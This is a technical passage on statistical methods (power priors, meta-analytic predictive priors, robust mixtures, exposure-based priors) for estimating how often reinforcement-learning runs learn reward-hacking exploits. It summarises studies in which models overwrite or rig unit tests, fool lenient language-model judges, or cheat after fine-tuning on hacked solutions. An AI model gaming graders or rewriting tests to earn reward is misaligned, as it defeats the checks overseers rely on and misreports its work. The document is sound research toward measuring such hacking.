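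Task difficulty affects how strongly training reinforces an exploit, because the algorithm scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same problem. These experiments used 16 answers per problem. If an exploit is the only one to earn the main reward, its score is almost four standard deviations above the group's average. If seven honest answers earn it too, the exploit's score is only about one standard deviation above. On easier problems, training therefore reinforces the exploit less and honest solutions more.

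Training length can make two environments look different when the exploit just takes longer to spread in one of them. Wong and colleagues found that hacking took hold an average of 70 steps later on easier problems than on hard ones. Stopping training between the two onset times would exaggerate the difference in p. Length matters less once the behaviour has settled. When they extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps, the hacking rates barely changed.

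The same criterion can mean different things in different environments. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking when exploits outnumber correct answers. If exploits make up 30% of answers, the run would count if 20% of answers were correct, the model's starting accuracy on the hard problems, but not if 49% were, its starting accuracy on the easy ones. This makes little difference if exploits usually spread to most answers, but it could matter for an exploit that levels off early.

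If p differs between environments, the analyst may still be able to treat them as exchangeable. Under the FDA's practical test, environments are exchangeable if seeing their values of p without labels would not help anyone guess which value belongs to which environment. Two coding environments that differ in small, unsystematic ways meet this test, but a hard and an easy version of one environment do not, because there is reason to expect less hacking on the easy problems.

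In such cases the FDA suggests modelling the difference with a parameter for the bias or a function that predicts the outcome from known features. An analyst could, for example, let the log-odds of p fall as starting accuracy rises. This requires reference runs at several levels of difficulty, which few projects have. The FDA also wants researchers to set in advance the rules for choosing sources, so that they can't pick only the favourable ones.

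### The power prior

The power prior is the simplest way to make old runs count for less. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, define it as an initial prior multiplied by the likelihood of the old data raised to a power between 0 and 1. If δ is the power and the initial prior is Beta(a, b), the prior for the new environment is proportional to

[p^k₀ (1 − p)^(n₀−k₀)]^δ × p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1).

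Multiplying out the exponents gives another beta distribution,

Beta(a + δk₀, b + δ(n₀ − k₀)).

Raising the likelihood of the reference runs to a power δ makes each one count as δ of a run. A power of 1 gives a reference run the same weight as a run in the target environment, and a power of 0 ignores the reference runs.

Each reference environment can have its own power. *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) gives their combined weight as the sum of each environment's power times its number of runs. Suppose two reference environments have ten runs each. The first shares the new environment's model and loophole, and the second differs in both. Powers of 0.2 for the first and 0.05 for the second would give them a combined weight of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 runs, in addition to the weight of the initial prior.

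The initial prior still matters, particularly if every reference run had the same outcome. *Hi3+3* (2020), a method for finding drug doses, starts from Beta(0.005, 0.005), which counts for a hundredth of a patient and puts nearly all its probability near 0 and 1. This prior is harmless when the old data include both outcomes, but when they don't, discounting them doesn't make the resulting prior cautious. After ten exploits in ten reference runs, discounted with a power of 0.1, it would give Beta(1.005, 0.005) and a 99.5% chance that the next run exploits. A uniform initial prior would give Beta(2, 1) and a 67% chance.

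The formula gives no rule for choosing δ. Ibrahim and Chen recommend trying several choices, including some that give the old data little weight and some that give it a lot. In their AIDS example, they analysed a trial of the drug zidovudine with 183 patients and borrowed from an earlier trial with 823. Of the five versions they tried, only the one that borrowed most heavily gave a 95% interval for the treatment effect that excluded zero.

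They also let the data help determine δ by giving it a prior. In the AIDS example, a prior mean of 0.50 for δ led to a posterior mean of 0.02 in one version, and a prior mean of 0.99 led to 0.53. With their original formula, multiplying the old likelihood by a constant changes the inference about δ, although it should change nothing. The normalised power prior fixes this by rescaling the prior for p to an area of one at each value of δ.

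Even then, the data provide little information about δ. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves that the posterior for δ does not concentrate at 1 even when the old and new data match perfectly, and that this holds approximately for binomial counts. If δ has a uniform prior, with mean 0.5, a perfect match can raise the mean to at most about 0.6, however much data there is. A researcher with a handful of runs therefore still has to choose how far to trust the reference environment.

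### Allowing for variation between environments

A power of 0.1 or 0.5 is hard to justify because it doesn't correspond to anything a researcher can observe. The meta-analytic predictive (MAP) prior bases the discount on how much p varies between environments. Neuenschwander and colleagues applied it to clinical trials in *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* (2010).

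Let θ be the log-odds of p, and suppose that each environment's θ comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The new environment's θ comes from the same distribution. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose priors for μ and τ.
2. Update them on the counts from the reference environments.
3. Draw a pair of values for μ and τ from the posterior, then draw a θ for the new environment from the normal distribution with those values.
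4. Convert θ to p, and repeat many times.

The resulting values of p form the MAP prior. An analyst can summarise them with a beta distribution or a mixture of betas, which makes the later updates easy. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes software for the whole procedure.

The variation between environments limits how much the old runs can ever be worth. Let σ² be the variance that a single run contributes on the log-odds scale, which is 1/(p(1 − p)), or 4 when p is 0.5. An estimate of θ from n runs then has a variance of about σ²/n. With unlimited runs in unlimited reference environments, a researcher would know μ and τ exactly, but the new environment's θ would still vary around μ with variance τ². Setting σ²/n equal to τ² gives the largest possible prior sample size,

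σ²/τ².

With only one reference environment, the limit is lower. The two environments' θ values are separate draws, so their difference has variance 2τ². Adding the uncertainty from having only n₀ reference runs gives a total of σ²/n₀ + 2τ². The old runs are therefore worth

σ²/(σ²/n₀ + 2τ²) = n₀/(1 + 2n₀τ²/σ²)

new ones. This also supplies a value for the power prior, δ = 1/(1 + 2n₀τ²/σ²). Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*, worked out such links in general, with exact results for linear models and large-sample results for others.

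The table assumes that p is near 0.5. Its second column shows the values of p one standard deviation below and above an average environment.

| τ | Typical range of p | Most that any number of old runs can be worth | Worth of ten runs from one environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 64 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 16 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.12 to 0.88 | 1 | 0.5 |

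If p typically ranges from about 0.25 to 0.75 across similar environments, ten old runs provide less information about p in the new environment than two new runs would. That range does not seem extreme for reward hacking.

Neuenschwander and colleagues found discounts of this kind in clinical trials. Control data from 930 patients in 11 trials gave a prior worth about 90 patients, while data from 363 patients in four trials that varied more gave one worth about 20. A single trial with 14 patients gave a prior worth 7. The smallest data set had the smallest proportional discount because chance already made up much of its uncertainty.

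The same reasoning weakens Beta(1, 19) considerably. Suppose that it did come from a reference environment, with one exploit in twenty runs. At p = 0.05, σ² is about 21, so with τ = 1 the twenty runs are worth roughly seven. After 7 exploits in 10 new runs, the posterior mean would be about 0.43, compared with 0.27 when all twenty runs count in full. (The normal approximation is rough with so few exploits.)

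### Two or three reference environments

The MAP prior depends on τ, which a researcher can hardly estimate from two or three reference environments. Suppose each reference environment had enough runs for its p to be known exactly, and let S be the standard deviation of the observed θ values. A standard 95% confidence interval for τ would run from 0.45 × S to 32 × S with two environments, and from 0.52 × S to 6.3 × S with three. The ends of the interval differ by a factor of about 70 with two environments and 12 with three. The limit on the prior sample size depends on the square of τ, so it would be uncertain by a factor of about 5,000 with two environments and 150 with three. With 11 environments, the number of trials in Neuenschwander and colleagues' largest case, the ends of the interval would differ by a factor of only 2.5.

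Medicine has the same problem. According to *Likelihood-based meta-analysis with few studies* (2018), half of the meta-analyses in the Cochrane Library, a large collection of medical reviews, combine only two or three studies, and the standard methods that allow for variation between studies perform poorly on so few. *Fixed-effects model* (2020) notes that most existing methods struggle to reliably estimate that variation in these cases. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) says that combining two studies that may differ "may be considered an unsolved problem".

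When there are few studies, a Bayesian analysis can still produce an answer, but the prior for the heterogeneity parameter τ largely determines it. In *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) found analyses of two to five studies in which the posterior for τ closely resembled its prior. A uniform prior for τ does not solve this problem, because it gives a proper posterior only if there are at least three studies. Röver and colleagues recommend distributions that are nearly flat close to zero and then fall away, such as the right-hand half of a normal distribution centred on zero.

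Röver and colleagues also argue that overestimating τ is usually less harmful than underestimating it, since an overestimate moves the analysis towards treating each study separately. For exploit probabilities, this means relying more on the new runs and the default prior. A researcher with one or two reference environments could repeat the calculation with τ at 0.5, 1 and 2, and report that these values were chosen by judgement.

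### Mixtures with a vague prior

A power prior and a MAP prior both fix the discount before the new runs begin. If the new environment turns out to be nothing like the old ones, the old runs keep their assigned weight. Heinz Schmidli and colleagues addressed this in 2014 with the robust MAP prior, which mixes the informative prior with a vague one:

w × (informative prior) + (1 − w) × (vague prior).

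The weight w is the prior probability that the reference runs are relevant. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* recommends adding the vague part when their relevance is in doubt.

Updating the mixture takes two steps. First, each part updates on the new runs in the usual way, as if it were the only prior. Then the weights change according to how well each part predicted the result. If the informative part gave the observed count probability P₁ and the vague part gave it P₂, the new weight on the informative part is

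wP₁/(wP₁ + (1 − w)P₂).

The reference runs keep most of their influence if the new runs resemble them, and lose it if the new results are very unlikely given the reference runs.

The vague part of the mixture has to be weak enough for the data to move it. Kelly and colleagues tried a mixture for their pump that put 99% of the weight on normal operation and 1% on a degraded state with a failure rate of about 1%. After 10 failures in 50 attempts, practically all the weight was on the degraded state. The posterior mean was still only 0.06, although the pump had failed 20% of the time, because the prior for the degraded state was equivalent to 150 attempts of data. The uniform prior avoids this because it is equivalent to only two runs.

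A single prior with heavy tails can have a similar effect. Kelly and colleagues also tested a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, on the log-odds of failure. With zero or one failure in 50 attempts, this prior held the estimate down. With two or more, the estimate rose about as fast as under the Jeffreys prior. Using the Cauchy prior requires numerical integration, whereas a mixture of beta distributions needs only the formulas above.

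The weight w remains a matter of judgement. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026), a review, cites newer versions that adapt the mixture to the data, including a self-adapting prior and priors based on empirical Bayes, which estimates parts of the prior from the data.

### From hard problems to easy ones

Wong and colleagues' experiments on task difficulty offer a test of these methods. They trained the same model on a hard set and an easy set of 992 problems each, with the same loophole, reward and length of training. Without monitoring, the model hacked in 10 of 10 runs on the hard set and 6 of 10 on the easy set.

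A researcher who has finished the hard runs and wants a prior for the easy ones could start from a uniform prior and update it on the hard runs. Counting each hard run in full gives Beta(11, 1), while counting each as a tenth of a run gives Beta(2, 1). The mixture below puts 80% of its weight on Beta(11, 1) and 20% on the uniform prior.

| Prior for the easy set | Chance of six or fewer hacks in ten | Posterior mean after 6 of 10 | Posterior standard deviation |
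|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no borrowing | 64% | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Power prior, one tenth | 42% | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Mixture, 80% and 20% | 16% | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Full borrowing | 3.5% | 0.77 | 0.09 |

Full borrowing does worst. Its prior made the observed result very improbable, a case of prior-data conflict, yet it produces the narrowest posterior. That posterior gives equal weight to the ten runs on hard problems and the ten on easy ones, so its mean of 0.77 is close to the overall share of 0.80 (16 in 20) and describes neither set of problems well.

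The gap between the two sets is unlikely to be chance. With independent uniform priors, there is a 98% probability that p is lower on the easy set. The later onset of hacking on the easy problems also suggests a real difference in how the model learned. The researcher matched five of the six conditions for borrowing, but the difference in the sixth made full borrowing misleading.

The one-tenth weight happens to be close to 0.095, the power that makes six hacks in ten runs most probable. But nearby powers fit almost as well. The probability of six hacks is 9.1% with a power of 0, 10.6% with 0.1, 9.8% with 0.2 and 2.3% with 1. The easy runs are therefore evidence against full borrowing, but they cannot distinguish a heavily discounted prior from no borrowing. A researcher who picked 0.1 after seeing these runs would also be using them twice, once to set the prior and once to update it.

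A power of 0.1 for ten runs corresponds to between-environment variation of τ = 1.3 if p is near 0.5. With τ = 1 instead, the ten hard runs count as 1.7 runs, the prior is about Beta(2.7, 1) and the posterior mean is 0.64. These conversions are approximate, especially here, because ten hacks in ten runs give infinite observed log-odds.

None of these priors accounts for whether the exploit probability is expected to be higher or lower in the new environment than in the reference environment. A power prior keeps the reference environment's observed share of runs with exploits and only reduces its weight, so lowering the power moves the estimate towards the initial prior and never past it. A researcher who expected easier problems to reduce hacking would have needed a prior with a lower centre, or a model with a bias parameter.

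The mixture adapts to the result. Under Beta(11, 1), exactly six hacks in ten had a probability of 2.3%, compared with 9.1% under the uniform prior. Multiplying by the starting weights of 80% and 20% gives 1.8% in each case, so the weights become almost exactly even. The posterior mean is halfway between 0.77 and 0.58. The posterior is also slightly wider than with no borrowing, because it includes the uncertainty about whether the hard runs are relevant. Other results would have shifted the weights further:

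| Hacks in ten easy runs | Weight left on Beta(11, 1) | Mean, mixture | Mean, uniform | Mean, full borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 85% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

With three hacks, the hard runs have almost no effect on the mixture. The starting weight matters most in the intermediate case of six hacks. If the researcher had put 50% on Beta(11, 1) instead of 80%, the posterior mean would have been 0.62. With 95%, it would have been 0.74.

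The mixture needs enough new runs to reveal a conflict, and many projects do not have them. Suppose the researcher had only three easy runs and the model hacked in two of them, close to the share in the full set. Under Beta(11, 1), two or fewer hacks in three runs has a probability of 21%, so this result would not reveal a conflict. The weight on Beta(11, 1) falls only from 80% to 74%, and the posterior mean is 0.80. The uniform prior gives 0.60, and the power prior with each hard run counted as a tenth gives 0.67. With three new runs, a discount chosen in advance would have protected the estimate from the poorly matched hard runs much better than the mixture, which relies on the new data to expose the mismatch.

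## Building a prior from measurements taken before training

Reference runs take as much compute as any other runs, and a single difference between environments can make them misleading. Measuring the model before reinforcement learning begins takes much less compute. Exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploit answers per step, depends on how often the model produces the exploit and how often the grader accepts it. A researcher can estimate both rates before training. With 256 answers per step, a model that produces an exploit in 2.1% of them and a grader that accepts it 61% of the time give an exposure of about 3.3. A prior built from these rates is based on how exploits take hold rather than on a count from other runs.

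### Exposure in 36 training runs

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts exploitation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with a second language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, and the experiment covered 14 known patterns of such answers. The group measured how often each judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems, and how often the model produced each pattern when sampled 16 times on each of 250 problems.

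Before fine-tuning, the model produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. The group therefore fine-tuned the model on a small set of examples in which each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%, before taking the measurements.

The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Of these, 24 used the four core judges, half on hard problems and half on easy ones. Another nine, all on hard problems, used the three held-out judges, which had no role in setting the predictions. The last three were control runs without the added examples, and none led to exploitation.

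The model learned an exploit in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to increase rapidly. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was first in only six of these runs, and the pattern that the model produced most often was first in two.

That result concerns which exploit comes first. The per-run exploit probability depends on whether any exploit takes off, and here the absolute level of exposure matters. In the main runs no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off. The core judges differed widely:

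| Core judge | Exploited runs, hard problems | Exploited runs, easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The exposure level of 1.92 comes from the core runs, so by construction no exploitation occurred below it in those runs. The runs with held-out judges are a fairer test, and the level correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine. The other run had an exposure of 2.74 but showed no exploitation.

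Exposure alone does not explain the easy problems, where patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 went nowhere. As in the coding experiments on task difficulty, an accepted answer counts for less when the judge also accepts many others. With eight answers per problem, of which the judge accepts a share q, its advantage over the group's average, in standard deviations, is

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones, so the advantage was 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. A pattern also gains nothing on average unless the judge accepts it more often than other answers. Lyu and colleagues built a second score that accounts for this, and it separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did.

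### Why 1 of 3 is not an estimate of p

The three runs with the DeepSeek judge, one of which was exploited, used different recipes, because changing the seed also changed which patterns got 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples. With this judge, the highest exposure passed 1.92 only for the seed whose run was exploited. The true p could be close to 1 for that recipe and close to 0 for the other two. Updating a uniform prior on 1 of 3 gives a posterior mean of 0.40, which might not be near the true p for any of the recipes.

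The main runs with added examples also shared three starting checkpoints, so an oddity in one checkpoint could affect eleven runs. Six further runs are more independent because each had its own checkpoint. Lyu and colleagues added only two patterns to each, chosen so that the model produced the higher-exposure pattern less often or the judge accepted it less often. The higher-exposure pattern took off first in all six runs, which is good evidence that the product matters and not just one of its factors. Takeoff came early, though, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, so the timing had already shifted between two versions of the same experiment.

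### From exposure to a beta prior

A regression can turn a measured exposure into a prior mean. The usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + β log x,

where x is the highest exposure of any known exploit. The analyst estimates α and β from earlier runs, inserts the exposure of the new recipe and gets a predicted probability, m. The regression also gives a variance v for the uncertainty about p. Matching the mean and variance of a beta distribution gives its prior sample size:

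s = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

If the prediction is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.15, s is about 6 and the prior is roughly Beta(4.9, 1.2). The variance has to include uncertainty about α and β, and about whether they apply to the new recipe. An analyst who leaves these out will give the prior the weight of far too many runs.

The 21 hard-problem runs with added examples are the natural data for such a regression. Twelve of the 13 with a top exposure of at least 1.92 were exploited, and none of the eight below it were. These data hardly determine β. Among the core runs alone, every exploited run had a higher top exposure than every honest one, a pattern called complete separation. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the best-fitting slope is infinite and the predicted p is either 0 or 1. Adding the held-out runs makes the slope finite, but only because of the single honest run at 2.74.

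A common rule of thumb asks for at least ten events per explanatory variable. Lyu and colleagues applied it to their own survival analysis, where the 12 first events in the main runs met the threshold but the seven in the core runs did not. For logistic regression the rule normally counts the rarer outcome, and only nine runs were honest. Shared checkpoints reduce the information further. If runs from the same checkpoint still had a correlation of 0.5 after allowing for exposure, the 21 runs would carry about as much information as five independent runs. That is too few to add a second variable, such as problem difficulty. A Bayesian analyst can keep the slope finite with a prior on β, but the estimate would then depend heavily on that prior.

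Grouping the runs by whether they fall above or below the level is cruder but more transparent. Starting from a uniform prior, exploits in 12 of the 13 runs above the level give Beta(13, 2), with a mean of 0.87, and exploits in none of the 8 runs below it give Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 0.10. As with any reference runs, these counts need discounting before they are applied to a different recipe.

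The timing of exploitation offers another route, one that takes account of how long the new runs will be. Over the 12 first events, the step t at which exploitation began followed

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x,

with natural logarithms and a residual standard deviation of 0.38. Onset therefore comes about twice as early when exposure doubles, as it would if an exploit needed a roughly fixed number of rewards to take off. Treating the residuals as normal gives a probability of onset within any number of steps:

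| Exposure | Median onset (steps) | Onset within 100 steps | Onset within 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1,280 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 1 | 281 | 0.3% | 57% |
| 2 | 138 | 20% | 98% |
| 4 | 67 | 85% | above 99.9% |

The fit includes only runs in which an exploit took off, so it overstates p at lower exposures. It puts p at 57% for a 300-step run at an exposure of 1, although none of the eight runs with a top exposure below 1.92 ended in exploitation.

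### An exploit that spread from 0.09%

The environment in *Steering RL Training* shows that these figures can transfer badly. With 256 answers per step, the model's starting rate of 0.09% for hacks and attempted hacks gives an exposure of at most 0.23, since some attempts may have earned no reward. This is about an eighth of the level below which Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation. Yet the exploit took over after about 80 to 100 steps in every observed run that had no intervention.

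Under the timing formula, a run with this exposure has about a one in two million chance of being exploited within 200 steps. Onset at step 90 would require an exposure of about 3, or 13 times the measured value. The real gap is probably wider, because *Steering RL Training* dates the onset by a stricter criterion.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain this. Even if the 0.09% came from as few as 4,000 answers, it would represent about four of them, and a 95% interval under the Jeffreys prior would run from roughly 0.03% to 0.24%. The upper end still corresponds to an exposure of only 0.6. The training settings differ a good deal more:

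| Setting | Lyu and colleagues | *Steering RL Training* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
| Task | Maths with integer answers | Programming |
| Grader | Language model | Tests that the model can overwrite |
| Answers per step | 256 | 256 |
| Answers per problem | 8 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00007 |
| Steps | 300 | 200 |

The learning rate is the most obvious possible explanation. It controls how far each update moves the weights, and it was 70 times as high in *Steering RL Training*, so a few rewarded exploits could have raised the rate of further exploits much faster there. The ratio may exaggerate the effective difference, because that project trained a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), which usually needs a higher learning rate than training the whole model.

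Group size probably contributed too. If only one answer to a problem earns the reward, its advantage is about 2.5 in a group of 8 and 3.75 in a group of 16. Difficulty explains little, because both models solved roughly a fifth or a sixth of their hard problems at the start.

The probability of an exploit may also depend on how many problems it works on. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that accepted one wrong answer to each. They kept the grader's error rate fixed and varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. When each problem had a different one, training reduced the share of rewarded answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%. When all 64 had the same one, that share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between seeds. All problems update the same weights, so rewarding a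 wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed the effect.

A rigged test function works on every programming problem, so it resembles the wrong answer that all problems shared. The rise in that answer's rate also depended on the learning rate, averaging 3 percentage points at 0.001 and 60 at 0.003. The same starting rates can therefore lead to very different outcomes. The model had about 100,000 weights, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

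Nobody has varied these settings one at a time between the two experiments, so the cause of the 13-fold gap is unknown. A researcher who applied Beta(1, 9) to this environment would have given a 0.5% chance that all three baseline runs would exploit. After seeing them do so, the researcher would estimate p at 0.31, compared with 0.80 under the uniform prior. Counting each of the eight low-exposure runs as a quarter of a run gives Beta(1, 3) and a posterior mean of 0.57, which is closer to the observed rate of three in three but still well below it.

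Assuming the opposite, that Qwen models pick up exploits easily, would not be safe either. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks.

### Hacking examples in the fine-tuning data

A model's earlier training data can also inform a prior. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an environment built around a number game, in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. The model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle to an easier one or rewriting the test.

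Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these were hacks because o4-mini had sometimes cheated on puzzles it could not solve. During reinforcement learning after this fine-tuning, two of the six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, began hacking within 100 steps and hacked in 80% to 90% of their answers at the peak. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero despite being fine-tuned on the same examples.

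*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, summarises these results as 2 of 8 models hacking without fine-tuning and 2 of 6 with it. Comparing the two counts would hide the effect of fine-tuning, because the six were the models that had not hacked the first time. Among those six, the count rose from zero to two. Some rise could have happened by chance, because the six were selected for not having hacked.

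Two other experiments provide stronger evidence. In the first, the group removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the same training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and hacking stayed near zero. In the second, they fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Three smaller models began hacking sooner when the share of hacks was higher.

Exposure fits some of these results surprisingly well. If a fine-tuned model hacks as often as its examples did, and each step has 32 problems with 8 answers each, the exposure is about 256 × 0.012, or 3.1. The timing formula then gives a median onset of 89 steps, consistent with the onset in the two models that hacked heavily. The learning rate was 0.000003, much closer to that of Lyu and colleagues than to that of *Steering RL Training*. But the exposure calculation would have predicted heavy hacking in all six models, and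 only two did hack heavily.

The counts are also shares of models rather than of repeated runs, so they should not be used as a k of n for any one recipe. They could inform a prior for an untried model, but mostly for a Qwen model, because Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from that family.

### When the starting rates are hard to measure or do not last

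The exploits that matter may be too rare to find by sampling. According to Lyu and colleagues, a pattern that never appears in 4,000 answers could still have an exposure of up to 0.19. That is close to the 0.23 from which the rigged test function took over.

In a study of early indicators of reward hacking, EleutherAI tried to measure rarer exploits with importance sampling. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards an exploit, counted how often the model went on to exploit, and weighted the results by how likely it was to write those words unprompted. Early in training, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. At the first checkpoint the estimate was 3 in a billion, while plain sampling found about 3 in 10,000. In a run with 51,200 answers, an exploit would be extremely unlikely at the first rate, while the second would produce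 about 15.

The method failed because most of the early exploits looked accidental, with no reasoning about cheating beforehand. The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. After two checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated exploits that later became common from those that did not. However, this was an easy test with 16 cases, and the models learned by fine-tuning on examples, not by reinforcement learning.

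Exploit rates measured before training can go out of date within a few steps, even if they were accurate. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models write access to the tests for programming problems. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but their versions usually contained checks that their own solutions failed, so they earned little reward. After about ten steps, they went back to solving the problems. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, this time with code that checked nothing, and the exploit succeeded. Both models followed this pattern in all five seeds.

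A measurement at step 0 would have found that the models often attempted the exploit but were rarely rewarded for it. They were using a clumsy version, which they soon replaced. A researcher can guard against underestimating the exploit in this way by writing the most effective version by hand and testing whether the grader accepts it, as Lyu and colleagues did with their fixed patterns. Predicting how often the model will come to produce that version is harder.

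A pattern is also more likely to spread if it tends to accompany good answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a grader that also accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. For each phrase they calculated a conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing it would have earned from a perfect grader. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage could still spread, because training reinforced them along with the correct answers, while those with a negative one tended to die out. Two exploits with the same exposure can therefore differ in how likely they are to spread. If correct labels are available, conditional advantage can be measured from the same samples of the starting model.

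Deng and colleagues replace the single exposure figure with a simulator of training. They fit it to runs of some reference recipes and use it to predict when hacking will become dominant under recipes with different learning rates, problem orders or numbers of answers per problem. One of its outputs is the 20th percentile of the onset step. If a planned run ends at that step, the simulator's estimate of p is 0.2, which can serve as a prior mean. Building and testing the simulator took 325 runs and about 9,000 processor-hours. All the runs used two loopholes and two sizes of Qwen3, so a team with a new kind of exploit would need reference runs of its own.

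## How informative priors mislead and how they are misused

An informative prior can mislead even when every run behind it is real and the arithmetic is right, usually because someone selected or counted the evidence badly. The error matters most when there are only three or five new runs, which are too few to correct it.

### The same runs in the prior and the data

Suppose that no exploit occurs in three runs. Updating a uniform prior on these runs gives Beta(1, 4), with a 95% upper bound of 0.53. If the analyst then uses Beta(1, 4) as an informative prior and updates it on the same three runs, the result is Beta(1, 7), and the bound drops to 0.35 only because the runs are counted twice.

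Counting the same data twice is harder to notice when some runs contain an exploit and others don't, because the estimate stays near the observed rate while the interval shrinks. Counting a result of one exploit in five runs twice lowers the posterior mean only from 0.29 to 0.25, but lowers the top of the 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.52.

The double use of data tends to be indirect. A laboratory may build its prior from all its past runs and forget that these include pilot runs it is also reporting as data. Or an analyst may use Lyu and colleagues' exposure level of 1.92 to set a prior for the core runs that produced it, and then update on those same runs.

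To avoid counting a run twice, analysts can list every run by seed and checkpoint and assign each one to either the prior or the data. A pilot run that influenced a or b in any way belongs to the prior. Moving it from the data to the prior at full weight leaves the posterior unchanged.

### Reference environments chosen after the result

Suppose two of five runs exploit in a new environment, and a team can borrow data from six reference environments with ten runs each. If p is 0.3 in all seven, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the six will show no more than one exploit by luck alone. A team that borrows only from an environment with 1 exploit in 10 runs gets a posterior mean of 0.24, while borrowing from all six, with 18 exploits in 60 runs, would give 0.31. A team that wanted a higher figure would have about the same chance of finding an environment with five or more exploits,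 and borrowing from one with 5 in 10 would give 0.47.

Choosing a reference environment because it agrees with the new runs is also misleading, though it looks more innocent. If the team picks one with exploits in 4 of 10 runs, the posterior mean is 0.41, close to the 0.43 from the uniform prior alone, but the posterior standard deviation falls from 0.17 to 0.12. The extra precision is spurious because the team used its own result to choose the evidence that confirms it.

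The team can prevent both errors by fixing the selection criteria in advance and then keeping every environment that meets them. For clinical trials, the FDA also suggests settling the details of the borrowing before seeing the results of the trials to be borrowed. For training runs, a colleague could give the analyst a description of each candidate environment with the counts removed.

### Answers counted as runs

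Building a prior from answers instead of runs can make it much too narrow, because a single run can produce thousands of answers. In Wong and colleagues' first test of their intervention, hacks made up 0.9% of answers across three runs. Suppose they had sampled 1,000 answers from each run. Treating 27 hacks in 3,000 answers as if they were runs would turn the uniform prior into Beta(28, 2974), under which the chance of four or more hacked runs in the next ten is about one in half a million. Four of the next ten runs did hack. Counting the three runs as three observations would have put the chance of four or more at 21%.

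This prior contains two mistakes. All the answers from one run come from the same trained model, so even a million of them would reveal little about what a fourth run would do. The share of answers that exploit is also a different quantity from the share of runs that learn to exploit.

A model EleutherAI built in August 2026 illustrates the second mistake. According to its model card, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, the model exploited the grader in 2.1% of its answers before reinforcement learning, when the prompt asked it to hack, compared with 0.9% for the unmodified Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning led to near-total exploitation within tens of steps on problem sets rich in the exploits the model already favoured, but not on sets where those exploits were sparse. No single value of p fits both kinds of set, and 2.1% does not describe the exploit-rich kind.

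Each run should therefore contribute one outcome. Answer rates from the starting model can still inform a prior through exposure.

### Environments published because they hack

Researchers who want to test countermeasures need an environment where the model hacks when no countermeasure is in place. They may discard or redesign several environments before they find one, and readers usually see only the final one.

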